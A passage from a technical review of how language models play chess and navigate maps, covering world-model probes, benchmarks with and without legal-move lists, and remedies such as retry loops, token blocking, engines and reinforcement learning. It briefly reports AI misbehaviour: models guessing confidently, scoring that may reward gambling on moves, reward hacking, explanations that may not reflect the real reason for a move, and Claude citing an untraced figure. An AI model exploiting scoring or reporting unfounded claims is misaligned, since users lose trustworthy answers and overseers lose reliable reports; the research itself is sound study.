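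Vafa and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. In chess, 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 and 1.c4 e6 2.d4 Nf6 lead to the same position, so a model that has learned the game should allow the same continuations after both. They applied this test to networks trained on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. They also replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal ones, as a road closure might require, and counted how many routes remained valid.

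*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) later probed the same kinds of network. The table combines the results of the two studies. In the third column, 1 is a perfect score. The last column gives the share of intersections that a probe recognised at least 90% of the time.

| Routes in the training data | Legal next turns | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes with 1% random detours | Intersections recognised |
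|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 69% | 12.7% |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 52% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets, and they concluded that the network was far from recovering the real map.

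Beckmann and colleagues dispute this for the random-walk network. Their probes found an accurate map of the intersections and streets. When they edited the network's internal record of its location, it usually chose a turn that was correct for the new location. Its illegal turns came mostly from errors in tracking its location. The signal for the current intersection weakened on long rides far from the destination, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

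They also checked 146 pairs of routes from the stricter test. The network had the correct location after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, on the continuations, so the test partly measures how hard the continuations are.

The network can track the wrong location and still make a legal turn, because it represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways and can mix them up. The rate of illegal moves can therefore understate how often a network has the wrong location.

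This reply covers only one of the three networks. The other two, trained on the shortest routes, recognised few intersections reliably, and a few detours ruined many of their routes, so the original criticism still applies to them. In Othello, Vafa and colleagues similarly found that a network trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on about 140,000 championship games failed them. Human games cover a narrow range of positions, just as the shortest routes cover a narrow range of streets. Karvonen's results suggest that training on many more games can partly make up for this.

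Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with enough clues to fix the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and not the other, and it scored only 0.21 for consistency. The test used models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may do better.

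### What a fixed number of layers can track

Part of the difficulty is that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. One with 48 layers does 48 rounds of calculation before it produces the next token, whether the game so far has ten moves or a thousand. An ordinary program updates the board once per move, so a thousand moves take a thousand updates in a row.

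A network can take a shortcut by combining moves in pairs. One round works out the joint effect of moves 1 and 2, of moves 3 and 4, and so on. The next round combines those results in pairs, so each round doubles the number of moves covered. Seven rounds can cover 128 moves, which is enough for a game of 80 moves, counting both sides. Vafa and colleagues cite a proof by Liu and others that transformers with few layers can represent any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. But a network that could represent the shortcut may not learn it in training.

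The number of rounds still grows with the length of the sequence, so a fixed number of layers is eventually too few. The standard example is keeping track of five numbered balls while someone repeatedly swaps two of them. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can do this for sequences of every length. The limit doesn't apply to some simpler systems. For example, keeping track of whether a light is on only requires counting how many times someone has pressed the switch.

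This limit is a poor explanation for an illegal move early in a game, since large models have far more than seven layers. It also doesn't apply directly when the prompt contains the current position. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests the two situations separately by showing the board in some chess questions and giving only a list of moves in others. Most models can read a displayed board, but questions that require tracking the position through a list of moves still distinguish strong models from weak ones.

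Writing out steps relaxes the limit because everything a model writes becomes part of its input. If it writes out the board after each move, it only has to update the latest board at the next step, and the total calculation grows with the length of the text. Checking a pin also takes several steps in order, which may be part of why GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when it reasoned more.

Writing out steps can also help a model handle notation. Kalai and colleagues note that a model may receive DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted the Ds correctly, unlike DeepSeek-V3. A chess position written in FEN may cause similar trouble. But each written step can also introduce a copying error, as when o4-mini chose the right move in Checker Jumping and then left a checker out of the new board.

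### Why an unsure model answers anyway

None of this explains why a model presents a doubtful move without a warning. Part of the reason may be that most tests reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, and the other gave some credit for admitting doubt.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" nothing, but a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it then pays only if

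p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0, that is, p > t

At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is three points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints two.) A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline.

The argument about grading only partly fits chess tests. A player has to move, so a model can't answer "I don't know". Every position in these tests has at least one legal move, so a model unsure about Nc3 could look for a move that is more likely to be legal. Grading could explain why models don't warn that they are unsure, since a test that scores only the move gives no credit for adding that the rook's position is uncertain.

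*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that better grading can't solve the problem, because a transformer cannot detect when its answer lacks a basis. That claim is probably too strong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested whether internal confidence affects the decision to decline to answer. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) reports that confidence predicted that decision and, in one model, helped cause it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers.

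Stating the scoring rule in the prompt works less well. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 then changed that share by less than one point, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold. Moon reports that in the *Nature* version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), four larger frontier models did decline more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

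Kalai and colleagues' argument also doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grading. They name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but don't separate them experimentally, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out.

### Do illegal moves prove there is no world model?

Critics often cite illegal moves as proof that language models have no world model, meaning an internal record of a situation and how each action changes it. Whether illegal moves prove this depends on how strictly one defines the term.

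Under the strictest definition, from Balogh and Jelasity, a model is sound if its move is legal after every possible legal game, so a single illegal move shows that it is not sound. All 24 of their networks failed this test, and so would any commercial model that has played an illegal move. But people with a good picture of the board also play illegal moves, which is why FIDE's laws set penalties for them. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence about what a player has learned.

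Illegal moves prove very little under the weaker definition, which requires only that a model has some record of the board and uses it. Othello-GPT, Karvonen's network and the random-walk taxi network all break rules occasionally, yet experimenters have found such a record in each network and changed the network's moves by editing it.

The critics' better evidence is the pattern of errors. Illegal moves become more common in unfamiliar positions, although the rules are the same. Balogh and Jelasity's networks grew less reliable as the opening moves became stranger. Many of them also failed suddenly once games passed the longest length in their training data, though a network can fail there because it never learned to handle later places in a sequence. These results suggest that the rules a model learns are partly tied to the situations it trained on. They are compatible with the model tracking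 the board accurately, because a network can represent every piece in the right place and still lack a general rule for getting out of check.

Legal moves don't prove that a world model exists, either. The random Connect Four program makes legal moves without one, and the small models in *Legal Is Not Good* played worse than chance even when software limited them to legal moves.

Nearly all the probing evidence comes from small networks trained on a single game or a single city. Outsiders can't read the activations of GPT-6 or Claude. They can ask these models to write out the board before moving and then check whether the move is legal on that board, but the model may not have used the board it wrote down. OpenAI and Anthropic could probe their own models, which would show whether an illegal move came from a misplaced piece or a rule the model failed to apply.

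## Games in which the model is given the legal moves

Researchers who can't look inside a commercial model can still test it by doing part of its task and seeing what improves. In chess, a program can list every legal move in a position and give the list to the model. Any move the model copies from the list is legal, so it no longer has to detect pins or work out how to get out of check.

For the pinned-knight position, the list in UCI notation would be:

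`e1d1 e1d2 e1f1 e1f2`

All four legal moves are king moves, so a model that copies one of them can't play Nc3. But the list doesn't include the reason the knight can't move.

Kaggle's Game Arena gives models no such list. Two benchmarks from late 2025, LLM Chess and ChessArena, tested models both with and without one.

### Three actions and a random opponent

In *LLM Chess*, every move starts a new conversation that contains none of the earlier moves. The model can retrieve a drawing of the board in chess symbols, retrieve the list of legal moves, or make a move. It can move without retrieving either one first.

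The model has ten conversation turns to make each move, and three attempts at each turn to give a usable answer. If it runs out of either, it loses. After an illegal move, the harness returns an error message that includes the position in FEN. The game is a draw if neither side has won after each has made 100 moves.

Each model first played 30 games as Black against a program that picks legal moves at random. The score counts a draw as half a win:

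score = 1/2 + (wins − losses) / (2 × games)

A score near 50% can therefore mean that almost every game was a draw. In a slightly longer run of 33 games, GPT-4 32K scored 48.5% by drawing 32 at the move limit and losing the other by checkmate. It could make legal moves for a whole game but couldn't beat an opponent that had no plan. Only o3 at medium reasoning effort won every game.

### Losing without an illegal move

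*LLM Chess* reports that, among the 44 models that scored above zero, non-reasoning models lost an average of 71.9% of their games by failing to follow the protocol, and reasoning models lost 24.4%. However, its full results for those 44 models give averages of about 41% and 9%. The published averages seem to include another 35 models that lost every game this way, so they are too high for models that could play at all.

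Many of these failures were unreadable answers rather than illegal moves. For every 1,000 moves, the models gave about 123 answers that the harness couldn't read as an action and made about 75 illegal moves, so illegal moves were 37.9% of these errors. Both kinds of error count towards the same limit of three attempts, so it is unclear from these figures how many games ended because of illegal moves.

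Other games ended because the model ran out of turns. Claude 3 Haiku lost 27 of its 30 games this way, probably because it kept requesting the board and the list of legal moves.

A model that chooses good chess moves can also score poorly because it formats its answers badly. In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini each proposed an answer, and a GPT-4.1 model wrote the final one. The group scored 62.9% and finished every game, while DeepSeek-R1 had scored 32.3% on its own. A similar group raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. Groups of non-reasoning models never won, so the improvement probably came from combining one model's skill at chess with another's ability to format answers correctly.

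### What changed when the harness changed

*LLM Chess* also changed what the harness gave two reasoning models, both set to low reasoning effort. Each score in the table comes from 30 games against the random program.

| What the harness provides | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version with three actions | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
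| Both in the prompt, with moving the only action | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Three actions, with the board in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board in FEN, with no way to get the legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Three actions, plus the earlier moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |

Removing the list of legal moves lowered o4-mini's score by 8.3 points and Grok 3 Mini's by 26.6 when the board was given in FEN both times. Without the list, o4-mini still scored higher (86.7%) than in the standard version (73.3%), but those two versions also differ in how they show the board. The standard version uses a drawing, which leaves out castling rights and en passant, so the version without the list used FEN instead.

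o4-mini's 8.3-point drop is equivalent to five wins becoming draws, which could be chance. Grok 3 Mini's drop is much larger. Its score of 36.7% means it lost at least eight games. The random program almost never checkmated a reasoning model, so most of those losses were probably forfeits, which the list of legal moves had been preventing.

o4-mini didn't forfeit any of its 74 games in the standard version, so the list can't have helped it in the same way. Its rise from 73.3% to 96.7% must have come from better play, mostly from winning games it would otherwise have drawn.

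It is therefore surprising that the three actions led to much worse results than a simple prompt with the same information. One reason may be that o4-mini often moved without asking for the list. Another is that each request adds a message to the conversation and gives the model another decision, which could distract it from the chess. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

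A tool can also return correct information in a form that a model uses poorly. Switching the board from a drawing to FEN raised o4-mini's score by 21.7 points but made almost no difference to Grok 3 Mini.

### Engine opponents and the current leaderboard

The stronger models then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill levels. Its developers have matched these levels to chess.com ratings. The best of the models, o3 at low effort, reached an estimated rating of 758, compared with 611 for the average chess.com player. It scored 71.9% against the engine's 750 level but only 3.0% against its 1375 level.

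In these games, a model also lost if it took more than ten minutes to answer. At high effort, o4-mini timed out in eight of its 30 games against the engine's second level, so its rating partly reflects slow answers.

In *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, Saplin, who created the benchmark, reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* now combines games against the engine and the random program into one rating. In April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took first place with 1511, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. The previous leader, GPT-5 at medium effort, had 1087. A gap that large predicts a score of about 92% for the higher-rated player:

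1 / (1 + 10^(−425/400)) ≈ 0.92

Different models may lead the ranking today, since many have come out since April. The top rating doubled between the paper and the spring leaderboard. Because models can ask for the legal moves in these games, the ratings mostly reflect how well they choose among those moves.

### The same positions with and without a list

*ChessArena* has four modes of play. In Bullet, the model must answer with only a move. In Blitz, a non-reasoning model may think in writing before it moves, and Standard is the equivalent for reasoning models. In Blindfold, the model is given only the moves so far, as a long conversation, and has to work out the position itself. In every mode, the prompt can include or omit the legal moves.

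One test used 1,000 positions from the benchmark's games. The table shows how often the models' moves were legal and how often they were among Stockfish's three best.

| Model and mode | Legal, no list | Legal, with list | Top three, no list | Top three, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder-8B, Blitz | 4.5% | 59.3% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, Blitz | 9.8% | 96.2% | 2.1% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1, Blitz | 71.6% | 97.5% | 29.3% | 25.9% |
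| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Blitz | 68.4% | 99.6% | 18.2% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Standard | 85.5% | 99.4% | 40.5% | 37.6% |
| o3, Standard | 98.0% | 99.6% | 62.0% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Standard | 82.5% | 100.0% | 23.7% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blindfold | 44.6% | 94.7% | 10.9% | 22.7% |

The list of legal moves prevented most illegal moves but improved the quality of play much less. With it, Qwen3-8B went from almost never making a legal move to nearly always making one. But only 13.4% of its moves were among the three best, no better than the 14.8% for a program that picks legal moves at random.

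GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found a top-three move slightly less often with the list than without it, while Claude and DeepSeek-R1 found one more often with it. Each of the three drops is only about three points, so chance could explain any one of them. If the difference is real, *ChessArena* offers a plausible reason, that models with a list sometimes pick a move from it without analysing the position. In one example, Qwen3-235B immediately chose a pawn move from the list. Without the list, it compared five candidate moves and chose a better one.

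The DeepSeek-R1 results suggest that a list of legal moves can also hide a model's failure to track the board from anyone who checks only whether its moves are legal. In Blindfold mode, the list raised the model's share of legal moves from 44.6% to 94.7%, almost as high as when it was given the position. But it found a top-three move only 22.7% of the time, compared with 32.7% when it was given the position.

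### Unreadable answers in full games

*ChessArena* allows five retries per move in full games and reports illegal moves separately from answers the software couldn't read. In Standard mode, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of legal moves cut illegal moves from 9.2% of attempts to 0.5%, but unreadable answers fell only from 38.5% to 31.8%.

The most extreme case is o3. Without a list of legal moves, 51.1% of its attempts were unreadable and 1.6% were illegal moves, yet it still had the highest rating of any language model. A benchmark that counted both as illegal would have reported an illegal-move rate of 52.7%. On the single positions, however, 98.0% of its answers were legal moves, so something about the full games, such as the way the software read its answers, may have caused many of the failures.

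Giving models the list of legal moves raised their ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1819 with the list and 1616 without it, and GPT-4.1 in Blitz 1686 with it and 1623 without it. The program that played random moves was rated 1524. But no language model won a game against Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players, even though some models had the list. These results are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

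### A figure with no known source

*ChessBench*, which Claude wrote and jonathan published, claims that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. Claude cited the benchmark's pages on coherence, Elo and accuracy, but no page on an experiment with lists. It also didn't give the version of Opus, the prompt or the number of moves, so the claim remains untraced.

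Both numbers are oddly low compared with those in ChessArena, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Blitz made legal moves 68.4% of the time without a list of legal moves and 99.6% with one. If the figure does come from a real test, the test software may have counted many unreadable answers as illegal moves.

Claude called the result the "decisive test" of its claim that models fail to keep track of the board. Even an accurate figure couldn't establish the claim, because a list of legal moves also spares the model from working out what the rules allow. Claude conceded this later in the same passage.

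### Training a model to choose better moves

The team behind *ChessArena* also trained Qwen3-8B to play chess, in three steps:

1. They trained it on about 12,000 examples of chess discussion and board exercises.
2. They trained it on about 21,000 answers from stronger models, keeping only answers whose move was among Stockfish's three best. They added 652 conversations in which a model had corrected an illegal move.
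3. They let it practise on 56,000 positions. It earned 0.1 points for a readable answer, another 0.3 if the move was legal, and another 0.6 if the move was among the three best.

Without a list of legal moves, the resulting model, Qwen3-8B-Chess, made a legal move 87.6% of the time, up from 9.8%. With the list, it found a top-three move 40.2% of the time, up from 13.4% and better than GPT-4.1.

With the list, however, its share of legal moves fell from 96.9% after the second step to 92.9% after the third. The scoring may have contributed to this. A safe but ordinary legal move earned 0.4 points. A move with probability p of being among the best, and otherwise illegal, earned on average

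p + 0.1(1 − p)

which is more than 0.4 whenever p is above one third. The scoring could therefore reward a model for gambling on a strong-looking move without checking that it was on the list. Most of the test positions were also ones that this model found hard. In full games with the list, only 0.2% of its attempts were illegal.

Without the list of legal moves, 30.7% of its attempts in full games were illegal, and its rating fell from 1776 to 1472, below that of the random program. Each rating comes from only 16 games, but the difference is large. *ChessArena* suggests that the model may still rely on memorisation. The model may also have learned to depend on the list, since the practice prompts printed in the paper include one.

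### The reasons stay wrong

A model given a list of legal moves can still misstate the rules when it explains its choice. *ChessArena* prints an answer its trained model gave early in the practice stage, for a position in which White's king can capture an undefended bishop. The model overlooked the capture, recommended a rook check and claimed that the rook could "potentially promote", which only pawns can do.

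Later in training, the model found the capture and correctly stated that nothing defended the bishop. As evidence, it noted that Black had no pawn on g5 that could move to g4. This doesn't support the conclusion, because a pawn on g4 wouldn't defend a bishop on h4. Training rewarded good moves regardless of the reasoning behind them, and the paper acknowledges that its training data may contain good moves with flawed reasoning.

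More deliberation doesn't guarantee better reasons. When Qwen3-235B compared five moves without being given a list of legal ones, it called the opening a Scotch Game and described the material as equal. The position was from a Sicilian Defence, and Black was a pawn ahead.

Saplin also asked models to reflect before choosing from the list, which made their answers longer but didn't improve their results. In one answer, the model correctly copied a legal move of Black's h-pawn from the list, but the extra text added only a false reason for it, claiming that the move would prepare to "fianchetto" a bishop. That means developing the bishop to the square in front of the knight's starting square, and moving the h-pawn doesn't clear the way for it.

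### Moves that aren't on the list

Some models propose illegal moves even when they are given a list of the legal ones. The worst case in *ChessArena* was Seed-Coder-8B, a small model built for programming. In full games with the list, 43.5% of its attempts were illegal moves and another 14.9% were unreadable.

Saplin describes a game in which a model played without trouble until move 74, then couldn't choose correctly from a list of about ten moves. He suspects that the code for one of the moves was rare in the model's training data, and that the model replaced it with a similar, more familiar one. This is a guess based on reading the logs, but it fits how language models work. Putting a move in the prompt makes the model more likely to write it, but the model can still write a move that isn't on the list.

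The prompt may add to the problem. In the standard version of *LLM Chess*, the models always play Black, but the instructions show how to write a move using e2e4, an opening move for White. A model that copied the example would almost always make an illegal move.

To rule out illegal moves completely, the harness has to stop the model from writing anything that isn't on the list, as the software in *Legal Is Not Good* did.

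## Checkers, engines and training as remedies

Four remedies are common: using software to stop the model from writing an illegal move, rejecting the move and asking again, letting a chess engine choose, and training the model with a checker's verdicts.

| Design | What it guarantees, if the checker or engine is right | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reject and retry | No forbidden answer gets through | Extra calls, and sometimes no answer |
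| Block forbidden tokens | Every finished answer obeys the rule | Access to the model's probabilities, and sometimes worse answers |
| Engine chooses, model explains | The move is as good as the engine's | An engine for the subject, and reasons written after the choice |
| Train with the checker's verdicts | Nothing about any single answer | Training, and a model that may exploit the scoring |

### Reject and retry

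The simplest design is a loop around the model:

```
message = ""
repeat up to N times:
    move = ask_model(position, message)
    if is_legal(position, move):
        return move
    message = "Illegal move: " + move
return "no move found"
```

If each attempt fails independently with probability q and retries are unlimited, the model needs an average of 1/(1 − q) calls per move, or about 1.4 when q is 30%. In practice, failures cluster in hard positions, so a capped retry loop may run out of attempts where the player most needs advice.

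The error message may not help much. *LLM Chess* gives an example that includes the illegal move, b6c5, and repeats the position in FEN. It doesn't explain that the model was playing Black and tried to move White's knight, or that a knight can't move one square diagonally.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed a similar loop for planning. A language model suggests a plan, and separate programs called critics test it and send back any errors they find. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that if the critics are correct, any plan they pass is valid, but the loop finds a valid plan only if the model eventually proposes one.

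Travel planning shows how much the results depend on the model. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), each critic gave a yes or no and described any fault it found. GPT-4-Turbo delivered a plan for every request, but only 20.6% of its plans met every requirement, compared with 5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Withholding the faulty plans would have restored the guarantee, but most users would have received nothing. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones would probably propose valid plans more often.

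### A model that writes its own checker

Free software libraries can check whether a chess move is legal, but for many games someone would have to write the checker first. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a language model write the checker. They note that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Kaggle chess competition were due to illegal moves.

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes two Python functions. One proposes a move and the other judges whether a move is legal.
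2. The code plays in ten copies of the game at once, until it makes an illegal move, crashes or reaches a limit of 1,000 steps.
3. The model receives up to five of the failed steps, with their error messages, and rewrites the code.
4. A search program keeps the different versions and decides which to improve next, mostly favouring those with the best record of legal moves.

This took 14.5 rounds on average, and 64 for chess. The team removed any lists of available moves from the games' text so the code couldn't copy them. In new test runs on 145 games, every move was legal.

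The filter did not prevent every illegal move in these games when Gemini 2.5 Flash itself played, although the abstract states that it prevents them all. Some illegal moves remained in seven of the 16 one-player games that the team examined. The filter raised the share of legal moves from 68.0% to 98.3% in Peg Jump, from 84.7% to 96.6% in the Fifteen Puzzle, and from 88.7% to 100% in Minesweeper. Some illegal moves may have remained because the filter had learned from mistakes in the code's own moves, and a language model makes different ones.

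The filter also improved results. Across 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the filter won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. The team then had the model write code that played one-player games on its own. That code earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. It cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

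AutoHarness needs a game program that already rejects illegal moves, because the model learns from those rejections. AutoHarness saves programmers work, but it can't produce a checker for a subject that has no reliable way to check answers.

### Block forbidden tokens

A program with access to the model's probabilities can reject a bad token before it becomes part of the answer:

```
text = ""
repeat:
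    p = next_token_probabilities(prompt, text)
    repeat:
        token = draw(p)
        if token means "stop":
            if is_allowed(text): return text
        else if can_be_completed(text + token):
            leave the inner loop
        p[token] = 0, then rescale p
    text = text + token
```

In the pinned-knight position, every legal move in UCI notation starts with e1. Suppose the model begins to write e2c3, one character at a time. The program accepts the "e", rejects the "2" and allows only "1", so the model has to finish with a king move. The result is legal, but the model may have given all the king moves a combined probability of only 5%. If the model wrote its explanation before the move, the explanation will still be for the knight move.

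Code is harder to check while a model is writing it, because the checker has to determine whether unfinished code could still become a valid program. An ordinary compiler checks only finished programs. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built such a checker for much of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. In one example, CodeLlama 34B began passing a number to a function that requires text. The checker rejected the continuation that would have left it as a number, and the model instead added a command that converts it to text.

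About 94% of the compilation errors in the experiments were type errors, and only 6% were syntax errors. Blocking type errors reduced compilation errors by 75.3% on one set of programming problems and 52.1% on another. The share of new programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, because most programs had compiled anyway. The median time per problem rose by between 39% and 52%.

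Some outputs still failed to compile because the model never finished them. When the program stopped CodeLlama from sorting a number, the model converted the number to text instead, then kept adding pointless conversions until it reached its length limit.

Mündler's team got these results by letting each model write freely first and blocking tokens only if the program didn't compile. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on the same six models but blocked tokens from the start. The table shows the share of programs that passed all their tests on one problem set. The two studies used different settings, so only the comparisons within each study are reliable.

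| Model | Blocking only after a failed compile: without / with | Blocking from the start: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% / 30.2% | 35.7% / 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% / 81.8% | 82.3% / 72.3% |

Models did worse in nearly every setting when blocking applied from the start. Biagiola and colleagues attribute this to the checker being incomplete, meaning it rejects some valid programs. For example, it doesn't allow a function to call another one defined further down. A model that would have written a correct program in that style has to continue with code to which it assigns a low probability, and it may then ramble until it runs out of time or tokens.

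In a separate experiment that enforced only syntax, a complete checker improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. Making the checker incomplete reduced performance by as much as 97%. It therefore seems safer to let the model write freely, check the result, and use an incomplete checker to block output only if the result fails.

Most users of commercial models can't add such a blocker, because the companies' interfaces don't return the full list of probabilities. The companies can add one on their own servers, and some already do for data formats such as JSON.

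### Let an engine choose and a model explain

In the simplest version of this design, Stockfish picks the move, and a language model receives the move, its score and the expected continuation and writes an explanation. The explanation can still be false, like the mistaken reason for Kf2 in the pinned-knight position.

Queen, a model from Princeton, connects the engine and the language model more closely. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) joined a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero to SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose language model. Leela's network has 15 layers and represents the board as 64 sets of numbers, one for each square. Extra layers in the language model let it use these numbers as it writes. Early Leela layers feed early layers of the language model, and later layers feed later ones. The language model writes both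 the explanation and the move.

The team trained it in three stages:

1. A program generated questions with known answers, first about where the pieces stand and how they can move, then about the position after up to eight further moves. Leela and the language model stayed fixed while the connecting layers and some new chess tokens learned. On new questions, accuracy was at least 96% in every category.
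2. GPT-5.6 Sol explained 15,000 positions. The team kept the 8,602 explanations whose recommended move was legal and not a serious mistake, and trained the model on most of them.
3. The model named three promising moves and analysed the position after each. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, and Stockfish helped to filter out the bad ones. The model trained on the rest, and the team repeated this stage seven times.

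The next table gives ratings on the scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730. Leela's rating is from the same paper, as reported in Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 2071 |
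| Queen after the second stage | 1782 |
| The same stage without Leela | 514 |

A model that loses all 32 of its test games gets a rating of 514, the lowest possible. Novaknown reports that removing the engine lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, but this compares the finished model with an early version. The fair comparison is between 1782 with the engine and 514 without it, a drop of at least 1,268 points. A version that kept Leela but skipped the questions in the first stage also got 514, so the language model had to learn to read the engine's numbers before it could use them.

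The gap between Queen and Leela shows that this design doesn't fully preserve the engine's strength. Queen's lead over Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol is less surprising because only Queen had an engine. Each rating is based on only 32 games against chess programs, so differences of a few dozen points mean little.

### How good Queen's explanations are

Bhaskar's team used Stockfish to check the moves in each explanation, counting a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by 10% or more. On 1,000 ordinary positions, Queen's recommended move was not a mistake in 97.1% of cases, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But only 66.6% of Queen's full lines were free of mistakes, compared with 61.5% for Sol.

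GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the text from 1 to 5 on three scales, using Stockfish's best lines as a reference. The first scale penalises illegal and mistaken moves, more heavily if they come early in a line or affect the conclusion. It doesn't penalise bad moves that the explanation discusses as examples of what to avoid. The second covers false chess ideas, such as calling a move a fork when it doesn't attack two pieces. The third covers fluency.

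| Model | Moves and lines | Chess ideas | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |

Queen plays chess far better than Sol and Gemini but explains the ideas worse. Sol graded its own work along with that of the other two, and no people checked the grades, so its lead over Gemini is doubtful. Queen's low score for chess ideas is easier to believe. In the third stage, Stockfish filtered the moves but nothing checked the ideas, and Bhaskar's team suspects that false ideas passed from one round of training to the next.

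One of Queen's sample explanations in the paper recommends a reasonable queen move to c2 but includes the false claim that Black's knight on f8 is still on its starting square. Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

### Whether the explanation gives the real reason

Queen could also be copying Leela's top move and then making up a reason for it. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues took 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. Queen chose Leela's top move in 46.2% of them, so it doesn't simply copy. But it could still choose moves for reasons that don't appear in its explanations.

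The way the team made the training examples gives more cause for doubt. When Qwen3.8-27B merged three analyses, its instructions required it to recommend the move with the best numerical score, even if the text of another analysis sounded more favourable. The prose in these examples therefore didn't determine which move was recommended, though it may still describe what made the move good, because the scores came from analyses of the positions after each move.

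A stronger test would change the explanation before Queen names its move and check whether the move changes too. If Queen recommends the same move after someone reverses the argument for it, the argument probably wasn't the reason for the recommendation.

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) ran a similar test on a chess model that does part of its reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. Replacing these lists with the same fixed numbers for every position did not change how often the model's moves were legal. The model therefore didn't need the lists' content to make legal moves, even though they had looked like reasoning about the board. Written explanations may work differently, and they should be tested in the same way.

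### Reward the model for passing the check

The fourth design uses the checker during training, in a form of reinforcement learning. For each position, the model writes several answers, the checker scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. After training, the model works without the checker, so any single answer can still break the rules.

Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B in this way, with four answers per position. An illegal move, an unreadable answer or a false claim of checkmate scored −1, and a correctly identified checkmate scored 1. Any other legal move scored

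exp(−centipawn loss / 120)

which is 1 for a move as good as Stockfish's and close to 0 for a blunder. Each version of the model then faced the same 100 positions.

| Training | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | False claims of checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of written explanations | 38% | 9% | 28 |
| The same, then rewards | 52% | 10% | 0 |
| Imitation with silent reasoning | 48% | 10% | 19 |
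| The same, then rewards | 61% | 9% | 0 |

Rewards made the moves more legal but didn't help the model find the best one. The scoring may be part of the reason. Suppose three of the four answers are illegal and the fourth loses a rook, a loss of about 500 centipawns. Their average score is

(−1 − 1 − 1 + 0.02) / 4 ≈ −0.75

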